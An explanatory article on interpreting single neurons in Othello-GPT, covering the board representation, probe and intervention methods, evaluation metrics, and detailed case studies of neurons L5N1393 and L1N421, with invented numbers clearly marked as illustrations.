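# What single neurons do in Othello-GPT, and why explaining them does not fully explain the model

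## Othello-GPT and the parts of a neuron

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Like them, it is trained to predict the next item in a sequence, in this case the next move in a game of Othello, a two-player board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to find out whether such training produces only correlations between moves or also an internal representation of the board. The network receives only lists of moves, without the rules or any description of the board.

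Othello-GPT has since become a test case in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights and activations how it computes its output. Othello has exact rules, so a program can check a claim such as "this neuron is active when C0 is a legal move along the diagonal" in each position across thousands of games. Few claims about neurons in a language model are that easy to check. Researchers still don't know how much of the whole network they can explain one neuron at a time.

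### The game

The board has 64 squares. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* labels the rows A to H and the columns 0 to 7, and later work on single neurons has mostly kept these labels. Li and colleagues count columns from 1, so their C1 is Nanda's C0. A game starts with two black and two white discs on the central squares D3, D4, E3 and E4, and black moves first.

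*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides the rules for a legal move into three conditions. It must be the player's turn, the square must be empty, and the new disc must enclose an unbroken line of the opponent's discs, horizontally, vertically or diagonally, between itself and another of the player's discs. Every enclosed disc then changes colour. A player with no legal move passes, the game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. Four of the 64 squares start full, so a game has at most 60 moves.

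Suppose it is my turn, row B is blank, and the left end of the next three rows looks like this. The table also marks what happens if I play C0.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | blank, becomes mine | theirs, becomes mine | theirs, becomes mine | mine |
| D | theirs | theirs, becomes mine | mine | mine |
| E | blank | blank | mine | theirs |

My new disc on C0 and my old one on E2 enclose D1 along the diagonal, so D1 flips. C0 and C3 enclose C1 and C2 along the row, so these flip too. In the column, D0 belongs to the opponent, but the square beyond it is blank, so D0 doesn't flip. The diagonal and the row are each a board pattern: a blank square, then an unbroken line of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own discs. One pattern is enough to make a move legal, so C0, which has two, would still be legal if either were missing.

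A single move can therefore change discs several squares away, and one disc can change colour many times in a game. An ordinary program would keep the board in memory and update it after each move. Nanda points out that a transformer cannot do this, because it has a fixed number of layers and has to compute the board at every point of the game in parallel.

### The network

Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. They also trained a version on records of championship games, but the work on neurons uses the version trained on random games. Each move is one token, the unit of input. The vocabulary has 61 tokens, one for each of the 60 playable squares and one for passing. The network takes up to 59 moves and predicts the next move after each one.

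It turns each move into a vector of 512 numbers, the start of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Eight layers follow, each with two steps. First, eight attention heads copy information from earlier moves to the current one. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP, processes what has arrived. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps as sums:

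x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one raw score, or logit, per move, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Each of the eight MLPs has 2,048 hidden units, called neurons, for a total of 16,384. The neurons' input and output weights make up about 16.8 million of the network's 25.3 million parameters.

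Training penalises the network for giving low probability to the move that came next. The games are random, so no legal move is a better guess than another. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that when there are K legal moves, the best possible output is a probability of 1/K on each and zero elsewhere. The network therefore only needs to know which squares are legal.

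### A neuron in numbers

A neuron does two things. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function:

a = GELU(w_in · x + b)

The neuron then adds the vector a · w_out to the residual stream. Here w_in and w_out are lists of 512 weights each, b is a constant, a is the neuron's activation, and x is the residual stream after a rescaling step called LayerNorm. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so large positive inputs pass almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero.

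Take a neuron that should respond to the diagonal pattern in the example: C0 is blank, D1 is theirs, E2 is mine. Suppose that each condition has its own direction in the stream, of length 1 and at right angles to the other two. The coordinate along a direction is 1 when its condition holds. It is 0 when C0 has a disc on it, or when D1 or E2 is blank, and −1 when D1 or E2 has the wrong colour. Let w_in be twice the sum of the three directions and let b be −5. (All these numbers are invented.)

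| Position | C0 blank | D1 theirs | E2 mine | w_in · x + b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| C0 already taken | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.16 |
| E2 blank | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.16 |
| E2 theirs | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −0.004 |

The neuron behaves approximately as an AND of three conditions, because it takes all three to overcome the constant. The AND is approximate because GELU leaves a small negative activation when the pattern nearly holds. A description such as "active if and only if the pattern is present" omits this activation.

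Suppose the projection of w_out onto the unembedding vector for C0 is 1.5. When the pattern is present, the neuron adds 0.84 × 1.5, or about 1.26, to C0's logit, which multiplies the odds of C0 against any other move by about 3.5. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had log-probabilities near −2 and illegal ones near −11, a gap of about nine. This neuron would supply about a seventh of that gap, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

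A real neuron has 512 input weights, and three directions may not account for most of them. We can interpret those weights in terms of the game only if we know which directions in the residual stream represent which facts about the board.

### How the board came to light

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board using probes, small classifiers trained to predict from the network's activations whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, did badly. Even at the best layer, they got 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, while their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. The trained network seemed to represent the board in a form that linear probes could not read.

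A probe can be accurate even if the network does not use the information it finds, and a powerful probe may compute some of that information itself. To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues picked one square and changed the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top N moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrongly included or omitted move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The second set is the harder test because boards like these could not have appeared in training.

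Nanda suspected that the model used a simpler encoding. He noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, gave him the clue because it seemed to respond to one colour arrangement on black's moves and to the reverse arrangement on white's. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A disc's colour matters only because it shows whose disc it is.

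Simple algebra shows why the first linear probes failed. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m · t is +1. If the stream holds m and t as two separate directions, a weighted sum of them cannot give their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probe had learned to do so.

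When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as mine, theirs or blank, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer. In the same comparison, the linear probe for black, white and empty reached 75.0%, and the nonlinear one 98.7%. They also found a simpler way to make edits. To turn a disc from theirs to mine, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer, with no gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "blank" direction left 0.02, compared with 2.73. In this scoring the predicted set and the true set always have the same size, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.10 means that at most one case in twenty had any errors.

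Two other papers support this result. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, again got 99% accuracy from linear probes and near-zero errors after edits, even when they changed several squares at once. Their scoring was slightly different, counting a move as predicted if its probability exceeded 0.01. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a linear code for the board in smaller versions of the network, down to one layer with one attention head, though the deeper networks made better causal use of it.

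The linear code makes it possible to study neurons by comparing their input and output weights with known directions. There are 124 of these directions, with "mine minus theirs" for each of the 64 squares and "blank" for each of the 60 that can be blank. They would take up about a quarter of the stream's 512 dimensions if each had its own dimension. Nanda thought the network probably also packs further features into overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

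Othello-GPT only partly divides its work between early layers that compute the board and later layers that turn it into legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found evidence that the early layers compute the board. For instance, the "blank" direction is close to the opposite of what the first layer's attention heads write when a square appears in the move list, and by that point a probe can already tell blank squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy. But from about move 30 onwards, the network increasingly often has the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Edits to the board still worked in these late positions (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the network was still using it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits run side by side, including some that take less computation and need only part of the board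 when few squares remain blank. If they are right, a correct account of how the network turns the board into moves would still be incomplete.

### How well the network plays

Othello-GPT is almost perfect by the usual measure, which is how often the move it rates most probable is illegal. Li and colleagues found an error rate of 0.01%, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training set every game that began with one opening, a quarter of the game tree. Nanda and colleagues report an error rate of 0.1% on their own test games. When they applied the unembedding after each layer, the error rate fell from 21.5% after the first layer to 4.9% after the fifth and 0.4% after the seventh.

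Cao and colleagues asked a different question: how much probability does the network put on illegal moves? They let it play 1,000 games against itself, drawing each move according to its own probabilities, and report a figure that climbs to 7.1% at move 58. The caption of their graph presents this as the probability of an illegal choice at that one move. Their appendix defines the curve differently, as the chance that at least one illegal move has occurred so far:

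1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_t)

where p is the probability on illegal moves at each step. On that definition, 7.1% over a game comes to roughly 0.13% per move. It also means that the climb says little about late positions being harder, since a cumulative chance tends to rise even when the risk per move is constant. In the games the network actually played, 11.5% contained an illegal move by the end, or about 0.2% per move. The curve leaves out positions where a player has to pass and drops each game after its first illegal move, which probably accounts for the difference.

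Even so, one or two parts in a thousand is ten or twenty times the original paper's 0.01%. That paper counted top-choice errors, which happen only when an illegal square outranks every legal one. The larger figure is the total probability on all illegal squares. A log-probability of −11 is about 0.000017, so fifty illegal squares at that level hold 0.08% between them, close to the figure from Cao and colleagues, though none of them is near the top choice. When a small risk of an illegal move recurs 58 times in a game, about one game in nine will contain an illegal move.

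Singh and colleagues use a third measure, which counts a prediction as wrong if any illegal square is among the top K. It is stricter than the top-choice test but can still miss changes in the probabilities of legal moves. Suppose ten moves are legal, each with probability 0.1, and damage to the network reduces one of them to 0.05. That move is still thousands of times more probable than any illegal one, so the score does not change. Singh and colleagues therefore also count how often a move's probability falls below 1%, 5% or 10% of its original value. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all moves of p · ln(p/q), where p is a move's original probability and q is its new one. It is zero when nothing has changed and about 0.02 in this example. Whether the network "still works" after an intervention depends a good deal on which measure is used.

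### Testing a description of a neuron

The simplest test of a description is whether it matches when the neuron is active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a description as a prediction of when the neuron is active. Precision is then the share of cases fitting the description in which the neuron is active, and recall is the share of the neuron's active cases that fit the description. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose a board pattern is present in 50 positions, the neuron is active in 60, and both are true in 45. Precision is 45/50, or 0.90, recall is 45/60, or 0.75, and F1 is 0.82. Treating the neuron as a detector of the pattern instead swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same.

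These numbers can change with the threshold for counting a neuron as active and with the sample used to test the description. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, while Singh and colleagues count only those above a tenth of the neuron's maximum. To show why the sample matters, Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but "2001" is so rare in a random sample of text that the mistake would seldom show, so finding it requires looking for cases where the description could fail.

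F1 treats the neuron as on or off. R² keeps the size of the activation:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 means the description predicts every activation exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. A description can have a high F1 and a modest R² if it correctly predicts when the neuron is active but not how strongly.

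Neither kind of agreement shows what the neuron does to the output. Direct attribution estimates this with the least computation. The residual stream is a sum, so, ignoring any final rescaling, a neuron's immediate contribution to a move's logit is a · (w_out · u), where u is the unembedding vector for that move. Replacing u with a probe direction gives the neuron's contribution to a board feature such as "D1 is mine". Direct attribution ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output, so it can be misleading for neurons that act mainly through other neurons.

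Ablation takes those later effects into account. It sets the neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over many positions, and then runs the rest of the network. If the activation is normally high, zero may be an unusual value, and part of the damage then comes from the unusual input rather than the lost information. Using the average reduces this problem. Both versions can also understate a neuron's role if other components compensate for its loss. This is a concern here because Li and colleagues trained their network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it and so encourages redundancy. Nanda also saw signs of such compensation when he altered the network's activations.

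Huang and colleagues use a more exact test, the interchange intervention. They record a neuron's activation on one input, then insert that value while the network processes another input. For the diagonal neuron above, one could record its activation on a position with the pattern and insert it on one that lacks it. If the description is right and the neuron matters, the probability of C0 should rise.

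The last method, replacement, swaps the neuron's own activation for a value computed from the description and the true board, then feeds that value to the rest of the network. Singh and colleagues do this for whole groups of neurons, using decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board. Unlike ablation, which shows what is lost without a neuron, replacement shows whether the description has captured what the neuron supplied.

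### What a complete explanation would have to do

These tests suggest a standard for explaining the network rather than just describing some of its parts. The explanation should predict the neurons' activations in positions that weren't hand-picked. It should also predict which moves lose probability when someone intervenes on the neurons, how much they lose, and which moves don't lose any. Finally, the network should give the same output when the predicted values replace all the neurons' activations at once.

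Meeting the last demand is not enough on its own. A short program that follows the rules of Othello and gives 1/K to each legal move would produce output almost indistinguishable from the network's, but it would not explain how the network produces that output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also agree step by step. The first two demands are meant to ensure that the steps agree.

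The first two are also not enough without the last. A description with an R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of a neuron's variance unexplained, and these remainders may not cancel out across 16,384 neurons. Some of them may carry information that the network depends on. A complete explanation would also have to reproduce the small probability that the real network puts on illegal moves, which the program that plays by the rules gets wrong.

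## Neuron L5N1393, a diagonal detector put to four tests

The neuron in the worked example is a simplified version of a real one, L5N1393. Nanda came across it in 2023 and concluded that it responds to the same diagonal line, with C0 blank, D1 theirs and E2 mine. He examined it with four methods. The results of the first two fit this description, those of the third mostly fit it, and those of the fourth show that it is incomplete.

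### How Nanda found the neuron

Nanda took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game, ending with H0, and made a second version that ended with G0 instead. C0 is a legal next move only in the first version. He then copied activations from one version into the other and measured C0's logit. Copying activations this way is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention. Because the two versions share their first 29 moves, most of the network's activity should be similar in both, so the copying isolates the parts that depend on the last move.

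The disc on G0 may have flipped E2, since the two squares share a diagonal. That would have removed the far end of the line that made C0 a legal move. H0 shares no line with D1 or E2, so a disc there could not have flipped either.

Copying whole layers showed that the MLPs in layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered most. Nanda then compared each neuron's direct contribution to C0's logit in the two versions, and only about ten neurons stood out. Two of them, in layer 7, had large effects that almost cancelled out (+2.43 and −2.47). Finally, he patched the neurons whose activations differed most between the versions, one at a time. Putting any one of their values from the second version into the first did little damage. In the other direction, patching L5N1393 alone restored 75% of the difference in C0's logit.

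The two results are compatible if the network has several ways to recognise that C0 is legal. Removing one then does little harm because the others remain, but adding one to a position where all are missing can have a large effect. Nanda was not surprised by this, because the network was trained with dropout. But the 75% comes from a single pair of positions, and he chose the neuron because its effect there was so large, so its typical effect could be much smaller.

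### The strongest activations

To find out what L5N1393 responds to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games (3,000 moves) and looked at the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. On odd moves, when black plays, D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves the colours were reversed.

He had scored each square +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, then averaged the boards. With this scoring, a pattern that swaps colours every other move tends to cancel out. So he reversed the signs on alternate moves, which made the score show whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). In all 30 positions, D1 was now theirs and E2 was mine, so one rule replaced the previous two.

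The 30 positions are weaker evidence than they seem. The neuron tended to be active on every other move within a game, so some of the 30 probably come from the same game, with the same discs still in place. More importantly, they leave out the other 2,970 positions. The table gives invented counts for two neurons in a sample of 3,000 positions, 150 of which contain the line.

| Activation | Neuron A, line present | Neuron A, line absent | Neuron B, line present | Neuron B, line absent |
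|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Other positive | 115 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| Zero or negative | 5 | 2,845 | 90 | 2,844 |

We can treat each neuron as a detector of the line. Its precision is then the share of its active positions that contain the line. In the top 30, both neurons have a precision of 30/30. Across all positions, A's precision and recall are both 145/150, or 0.97. B's precision is still good, at 60/66 or 0.91, but its recall is only 60/150, or 0.40. B therefore misses most of the positions that contain the line, which nobody could tell from its top 30.

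### The input weights

In the second test, Nanda compared the neuron's input weights with the probe's directions, which doesn't require running the neuron on a sample of positions. He used cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each square, his "blank" direction was the probe's blank direction minus the average of its mine and theirs directions. The result again pointed mostly to C0 blank, D1 theirs and E2 mine.

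He also reports that the probe's directions explain 64% of the neuron's input. This is the share of the input weight vector, presumably of its squared length, that lies in the space spanned by the directions for the whole board. The three squares on the diagonal account for only part of the 64%. The figure does not measure the accuracy of the description or the share of the neuron's activity that the diagonal explains.

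A random vector would have about 24% (124/512) of its squared length in a 124-dimensional subspace, so 64% is well above chance. The remaining 36% could come from inputs unrelated to the current board or from flaws in the probe. Nanda trained the probe on the residual stream after layer 6, although this neuron reads the stream in layer 5, and he took the directions only from a version trained on black's moves. He also warns that the directions may overlap, in which case a weight along one of them is also counted under another.

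Even a perfect probe would leave out the neuron's threshold. In the worked example, the constant b was −5, and the neuron was active only when all three conditions held. If b were −3, the same weights would make it active even when C0 already had a disc on it, but the cosine similarities would be identical.

### The contribution to the logits

In the third test, direct attribution showed that L5N1393 strongly raises C0's logit, as it should if it detects a line that makes C0 legal. But it also raises D1's logit a little, even though D1 has an opponent's disc on it whenever the line is present and so cannot be a legal move. Nanda found this hard to reconcile with his description of the neuron.

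The effect on D1 may be harmless. If the neuron added a hypothetical 0.3 to D1's logit, D1's probability would rise from about 0.000017, a typical value for an illegal move, to 0.000023. Training would hardly penalise such a change, so it could persist as a side effect of overlap between the output directions for neighbouring squares. Alternatively, the neuron may have a second role in positions where D1 is blank. Only this second explanation requires the neuron to be active in some positions without the line.

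In the patching experiment, restoring L5N1393 had a much larger effect on C0 than its direct contribution could explain. The patch changed several neurons in layer 6 and weakened the layer 7 neurons that had lowered the logit most. Some of the 75% therefore seems to come from later neurons responding to L5N1393. Nanda guessed that the layer 7 response was an adaptation to dropout, but he did not test this.

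### The spectrum plot

A spectrum plot uses all of a neuron's activations, not just the strongest. It shows one histogram of activations for positions that fit the neuron's description and another for positions that don't. If the neuron responds to one condition and the description is right, the two histograms should be mostly separate. In Othello, a program can sort the positions, so the plot takes little work. Researchers had already used such plots for neurons in image models, including ones that detect curves.

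Nearly all of L5N1393's high activations came from positions with the diagonal line, but many positions with the line produced negative activations. Nanda concluded that the line was necessary for a high activation but not sufficient. A strong activation is therefore fairly good evidence that the line is on the board. This matches B's pattern in the table, although B's recall of 0.40 is invented and the real neuron's could be quite different.

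GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron with a negative activation is close to off. The description is still wrong about these positions, and the network must use something else to compute that C0 is legal.

Judging precision from the plot also requires knowing how many positions are in each group, which the histograms don't show because Nanda scaled each one to add up to 100%. For neuron B, 40% of the positions with the line have positive activations, compared with about 0.2% of those without it. If the line were ten times rarer, occurring in only 15 of the 3,000 positions, the same percentages would give six active positions with the line and six without. Precision would fall to 0.50, but the histograms would look the same.

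Nanda thought his description might be missing some detail and the neuron might still be roughly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one describable pattern. The missing detail could be a fourth condition, such as the state of another square. Adding it to the description would then move the negative cases into the other histogram. But the neuron might have small weights on many other squares that together sometimes outweigh the diagonal, in which case no short description would separate the two groups cleanly.

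It is also unclear how clean the separation should be. Nanda thought it unreasonable to demand that every position with the feature produce a higher activation than every position without it. He suggested asking whether the exceptions help the network predict moves or contribute nothing on average. A spectrum plot can't show this, and it can also miss a second feature so rare that it looks like noise or never appears in the sampled games.

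### A false lead about blank squares

Nanda made a related mistake with neurons in layer 4 and caught it before publishing. He took the neurons whose activations varied most and compared their output weights with the probe's "blank" directions. Each neuron seemed dedicated to recording that one specific square was blank. He was excited at first and planned to use the graph in his write-up.

Then he realised that the network shouldn't need such neurons, because attention can determine from the list of moves whether anyone has played on a square. It would be strange if the most variable neurons in layer 4 solved such an easy problem.

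The explanation was that the "blank" directions were close to the unembedding vectors. The neurons' output weights matched the unembedding vectors even better, with cosine similarities of around 0.8 to 0.9, so these neurons were probably promoting moves. Nanda had trained the probe after layer 6, by which point the network has largely computed which moves are legal. A legal square is always blank, so a high logit for a square is good evidence that it is blank, and the probe probably learned to use this. He also considered that the network itself might align the "blank" and unembedding directions for the same reason.

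For example, let u be the output direction for a move and v a perpendicular direction that represents only blankness, both of length 1. Suppose the trained "blank" probe has the direction 0.6u + 0.8v. A neuron that writes only along u then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the probe, although it writes nothing along v. Someone who checked only the probe would wrongly conclude that the neuron records blankness.

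Examining the strongest activations would not have revealed the mistake. For many layer 4 neurons, these activations occurred when one particular square was blank and some of its neighbours were occupied. This pattern is equally consistent with a neuron that detects the blank square and one that promotes a move there, because a legal move needs a blank square next to an opponent's disc.

The same problem could affect the second test of L5N1393. The neuron's input weights match the direction for "C0 blank", but part of that match could come from the neuron reading a C0 logit that earlier layers have already begun to raise. This is less likely to affect the matches for "D1 theirs" and "E2 mine", because neither is required for a move on C0 to be legal.

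### Illusions in other networks

The risk of relying on top examples was already known from language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) chose neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT and looked for a common pattern in the sentences that activated each one most. The pattern changed with the dataset. For neuron 221, the top examples from one set of sentences suggested a connection with song titles, but the top examples among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset had nothing to do with song titles.

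*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to ordinary text datasets containing only a narrow range of possible sentences. It recommends repeating such experiments on several datasets. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes the experiment as using four datasets and the top ten sentences for each neuron, and adds annotator error as another cause of the illusion.

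This remedy may be less necessary for some neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token and argues that they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. Its examples also come from the Pile, a varied collection of text, and each set includes examples from at least two parts of the collection. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

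L5N1393 also promotes one main token, C0, and Nanda studied it on the same kind of random games that the network saw in training, so a change of dataset is not the obvious worry. His description held up for the strongest activations but failed for weaker ones in the same sample. Checking the 30 positions with the strongest activations in a second set of games would probably have confirmed the description again. The remedy is to check positions that fit the description but where the neuron is inactive.

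Huang and colleagues count such cases in their scoring. They applied their tests to descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons showed little or no causal effect of the kind described. L5N1393 did better under intervention, but only in the one pair of positions that led Nanda to it. Huang and colleagues also question whether ordinary language is a good medium for such explanations and whether single neurons are the right things to explain. The doubt about neurons applies to both models, but the doubt about language matters less in Othello, where "C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine" has an exact meaning.

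### Whether anyone finished the analysis

Nanda proposed taking the positions that contain the line and inspecting those with the most positive and most negative activations. He would then refine the description and redraw the spectrum plot. If the histograms separated more cleanly, he would replace the neuron's activation with its average and check whether the network's output changed as the new description predicted. He invited others to finish the work, but nobody appears to have published a completed analysis of L5N1393.

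Later work has found similar neurons. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes one in a smaller network that plays on a 6×6 board. According to its weights, the neuron responds when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and promotes F2. This is the same kind of rule, applied along a row instead of a diagonal, but the evidence comes from comparing weights with probe directions, the same kind of comparison that misled Nanda in layer 4.

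Singh and colleagues come closest to the original neuron, L5N1393, though they don't name it. Their tool looks up which neurons respond to a given pattern, and their sample query is "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". The tool relies on decision trees fitted to each neuron and released with their code, so a tree for L5N1393 should be among them. The missing condition might appear in that tree, if it exists and is simple enough for a short tree to express. Someone would still have to test it by intervening on the neuron and explain why D1's logit rises.

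## Neuron L1N421, a rule for updating part of a column

L5N1393 responds to discs that earlier layers have marked as mine or theirs, and L1N421, four layers earlier, helps to mark them. Jennifer Lin found L1N421 in 2024 while working out how Othello-GPT computes the board state. She described this work in two notes, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* and *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. In both, she started from one square at one move of one game, traced the relevant signal back through the network, and then looked for the same mechanism in other games from a set of 50.

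### One neuron per square

Lin began with B3, the 30th move of the game she calls game 0. She projected the residual stream onto Nanda's "B3 is blank" direction and found that, by the end of layer 0, the projection already dropped at the 30th move. The layer's attention heads were enough to separate blank from filled at every move except that one. Neuron L0N1442 strongly lowered the projection at the 30th move and at no other. L0N1198 did the same for B5.

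To find the rest, Lin picked, for each move in game 0, the neuron that contributed most strongly against "the square just played is blank". Its contribution had to be more than 100 times the average size for neurons in that layer, and it could not make a large contribution in that direction at any other point in the game. Exactly one neuron per square seemed to pass both tests. For some squares, a second neuron passed the size test but also responded to other squares. Lin then checked by hand in 20 games that the same neurons matched the same squares.

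Layer 0 therefore appears to have 60 move detectors, one for each playable square. Their benefit to the network is not obvious. L0N1442 gets almost all of its input from the embedding, the vector that represents the move when it enters the network, and that vector already identifies the square. The embedding could have pointed in the "B3 is not blank" direction without a neuron. Lin suggested that the network has spare capacity and stores the fact twice.

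The overlap that misled Nanda in layer 4 is a problem here too, because a neuron that only lowered the logit of the square just filled would also seem to push against "blank". At least one move detector, L0N260 for A4, probably does more than lower A4's logit, because L1N421 takes input from it.

A move detector is active for only one move. After that, attention heads have to carry the information forward. They copy it from the embedding, because the heads in layer 0 run before the neurons. Head 0.2 (head 2 in layer 0) copies mainly from one move back, and head 0.3 from two moves back. Lin checked head 0.2 in 20 other games and head 0.3 in several. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 attend to moves an odd number of places back, and head 0.6 to moves an even number back. Lin only conjectured that these three heads together cover the older moves.

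### From A4 to the squares below it

Ownership is harder to compute than occupancy because discs change colour. Lin looked for a moment when the probe's reading of a square changed from one layer to the next, and found one in game 0 at the sixth move, A4. After layer 0, the probe gave C4 about equal chances of being "mine" or "theirs", but after layer 1 it correctly classified C4 as "theirs".

Most of the change came from the neurons in layer 1. Along the "C4 is mine" direction, they contributed −0.77, compared with +0.19 from the layer's attention heads and −0.07 from everything before layer 1. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. A few neurons supplied most of the −0.77, with L1N421 contributing the most. Its output weights push B4, C4 and D4, the three squares below A4, away from "mine" and towards "theirs".

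This fits the rules of Othello, because the disc just played on A4 is theirs, and any discs it captures down the column become theirs too.

Lin next asked what had activated L1N421. Part of its input came directly from the embedding of A4, and part came from layer 0 neurons, mainly L0N260, the move detector for A4. The simplest rule that fits is "if A4 was the last move, mark the column below it as theirs".

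### The rule in 50 games

That rule is sometimes wrong, because a move at A4 can also capture along its row or a diagonal and leave the column as it was. In 13 of the 50 games, at least one of B4 and C4 was not theirs after the move at A4. One of the two squares was blank in 6 of those games, and one or both were mine in the other 7.

Lin compared these games with OthelloScope, a website that displays each neuron's activations. When A4 was the last move, L1N421 was active in every game except the 6 with a blank square. So she revised the rule: if A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 both have discs, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". D4 doesn't need a check because it is one of the four squares that start with a disc.

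The table applies the revised rule to four invented positions, from the viewpoint of the player who moves after A4 is played. In the last two, A4 captures in another direction.

| B4, C4, D4 before A4 | B4, C4, D4 after A4 | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| mine, mine, theirs | theirs, theirs, theirs | active, right about all three |
| mine, theirs, mine | theirs, theirs, mine | active, wrong about D4 |
| theirs, mine, theirs | theirs, mine, theirs | active, wrong about C4 |
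| blank, theirs, mine | blank, theirs, mine | inactive |

To capture down the column, A4 needs at least one disc to enclose and another beyond it, so B4 and C4 must both be occupied. L1N421 responds to whether these squares are occupied but not to the discs' colours, which determine whether there is a capture. Cao and colleagues describe Lin's finding as a circuit for the flanking rule, in which the neuron updates the board to flip the opponent's discs. This overstates the finding, because the neuron responds the same way whether or not A4 encloses anything in the column. Singh and colleagues restate the rule with Lin's conditions.

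The rule works fairly well as a shortcut. If all 50 games included A4, the neuron was active in 44 of them, and in 37 of these (84%) both B4 and C4 were theirs. However, Lin's count leaves out D4, which can still be mine after a capture, as the second row of the table shows. She also checked the revised rule on the same 50 games she derived it from.

### How a blank square blocks the neuron

Lin used game 11 to find out how a blank B4 keeps L1N421 inactive. The table compares the neuron's input in game 11 with its input in game 0, excluding the neuron's constant term.

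| Source of input to L1N421 | Game 0, B4 occupied | Game 11, B4 blank |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.998 | 1.16 |
| Attention heads in layer 0 | 1.504 | 0.20 |
| Neurons in layer 0 | 1.121 | −0.58 |
| Attention heads in layer 1 | −0.081 | −0.305 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

L0N260 was active in both games. In game 11, however, a second neuron, L0N377, sent L1N421 a negative signal larger than L0N260's positive one. L0N377 was active in five of the 50 games, exactly the five in which A4 came before B4.

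L0N377 receives the same push from the embedding of A4 in both games, so the difference has to come from attention. Lin traced it to heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If B4 is already in the list of moves, these heads attend to it and send a large negative signal that keeps L0N377 inactive, so L1N421 can activate. If B4 isn't in the list, there is no disc on that square and no negative signal, so L0N377 activates and blocks L1N421.

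L0N377 does not seem to be the whole explanation. In the table, the input from layer 0's neurons fell by 1.70 between the two games, but the input directly from layer 0's attention heads also fell, by 1.30. Lin did not interpret this direct input beyond observing that in game 0 it was spread about equally over the heads. The two positions differ in many other ways, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with B4. But the heads could also give L1N421 information about which squares are occupied.

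A second mechanism would also help explain C4's effect, because L0N377 cannot explain game 36, where B4 was occupied, C4 was blank and L1N421 stayed inactive. Lin presumed that some similar mechanism exists but did not look for it. Game 36 was the only one of the 50 in which C4 was the blank square, so the evidence for the C4 condition comes from a single position.

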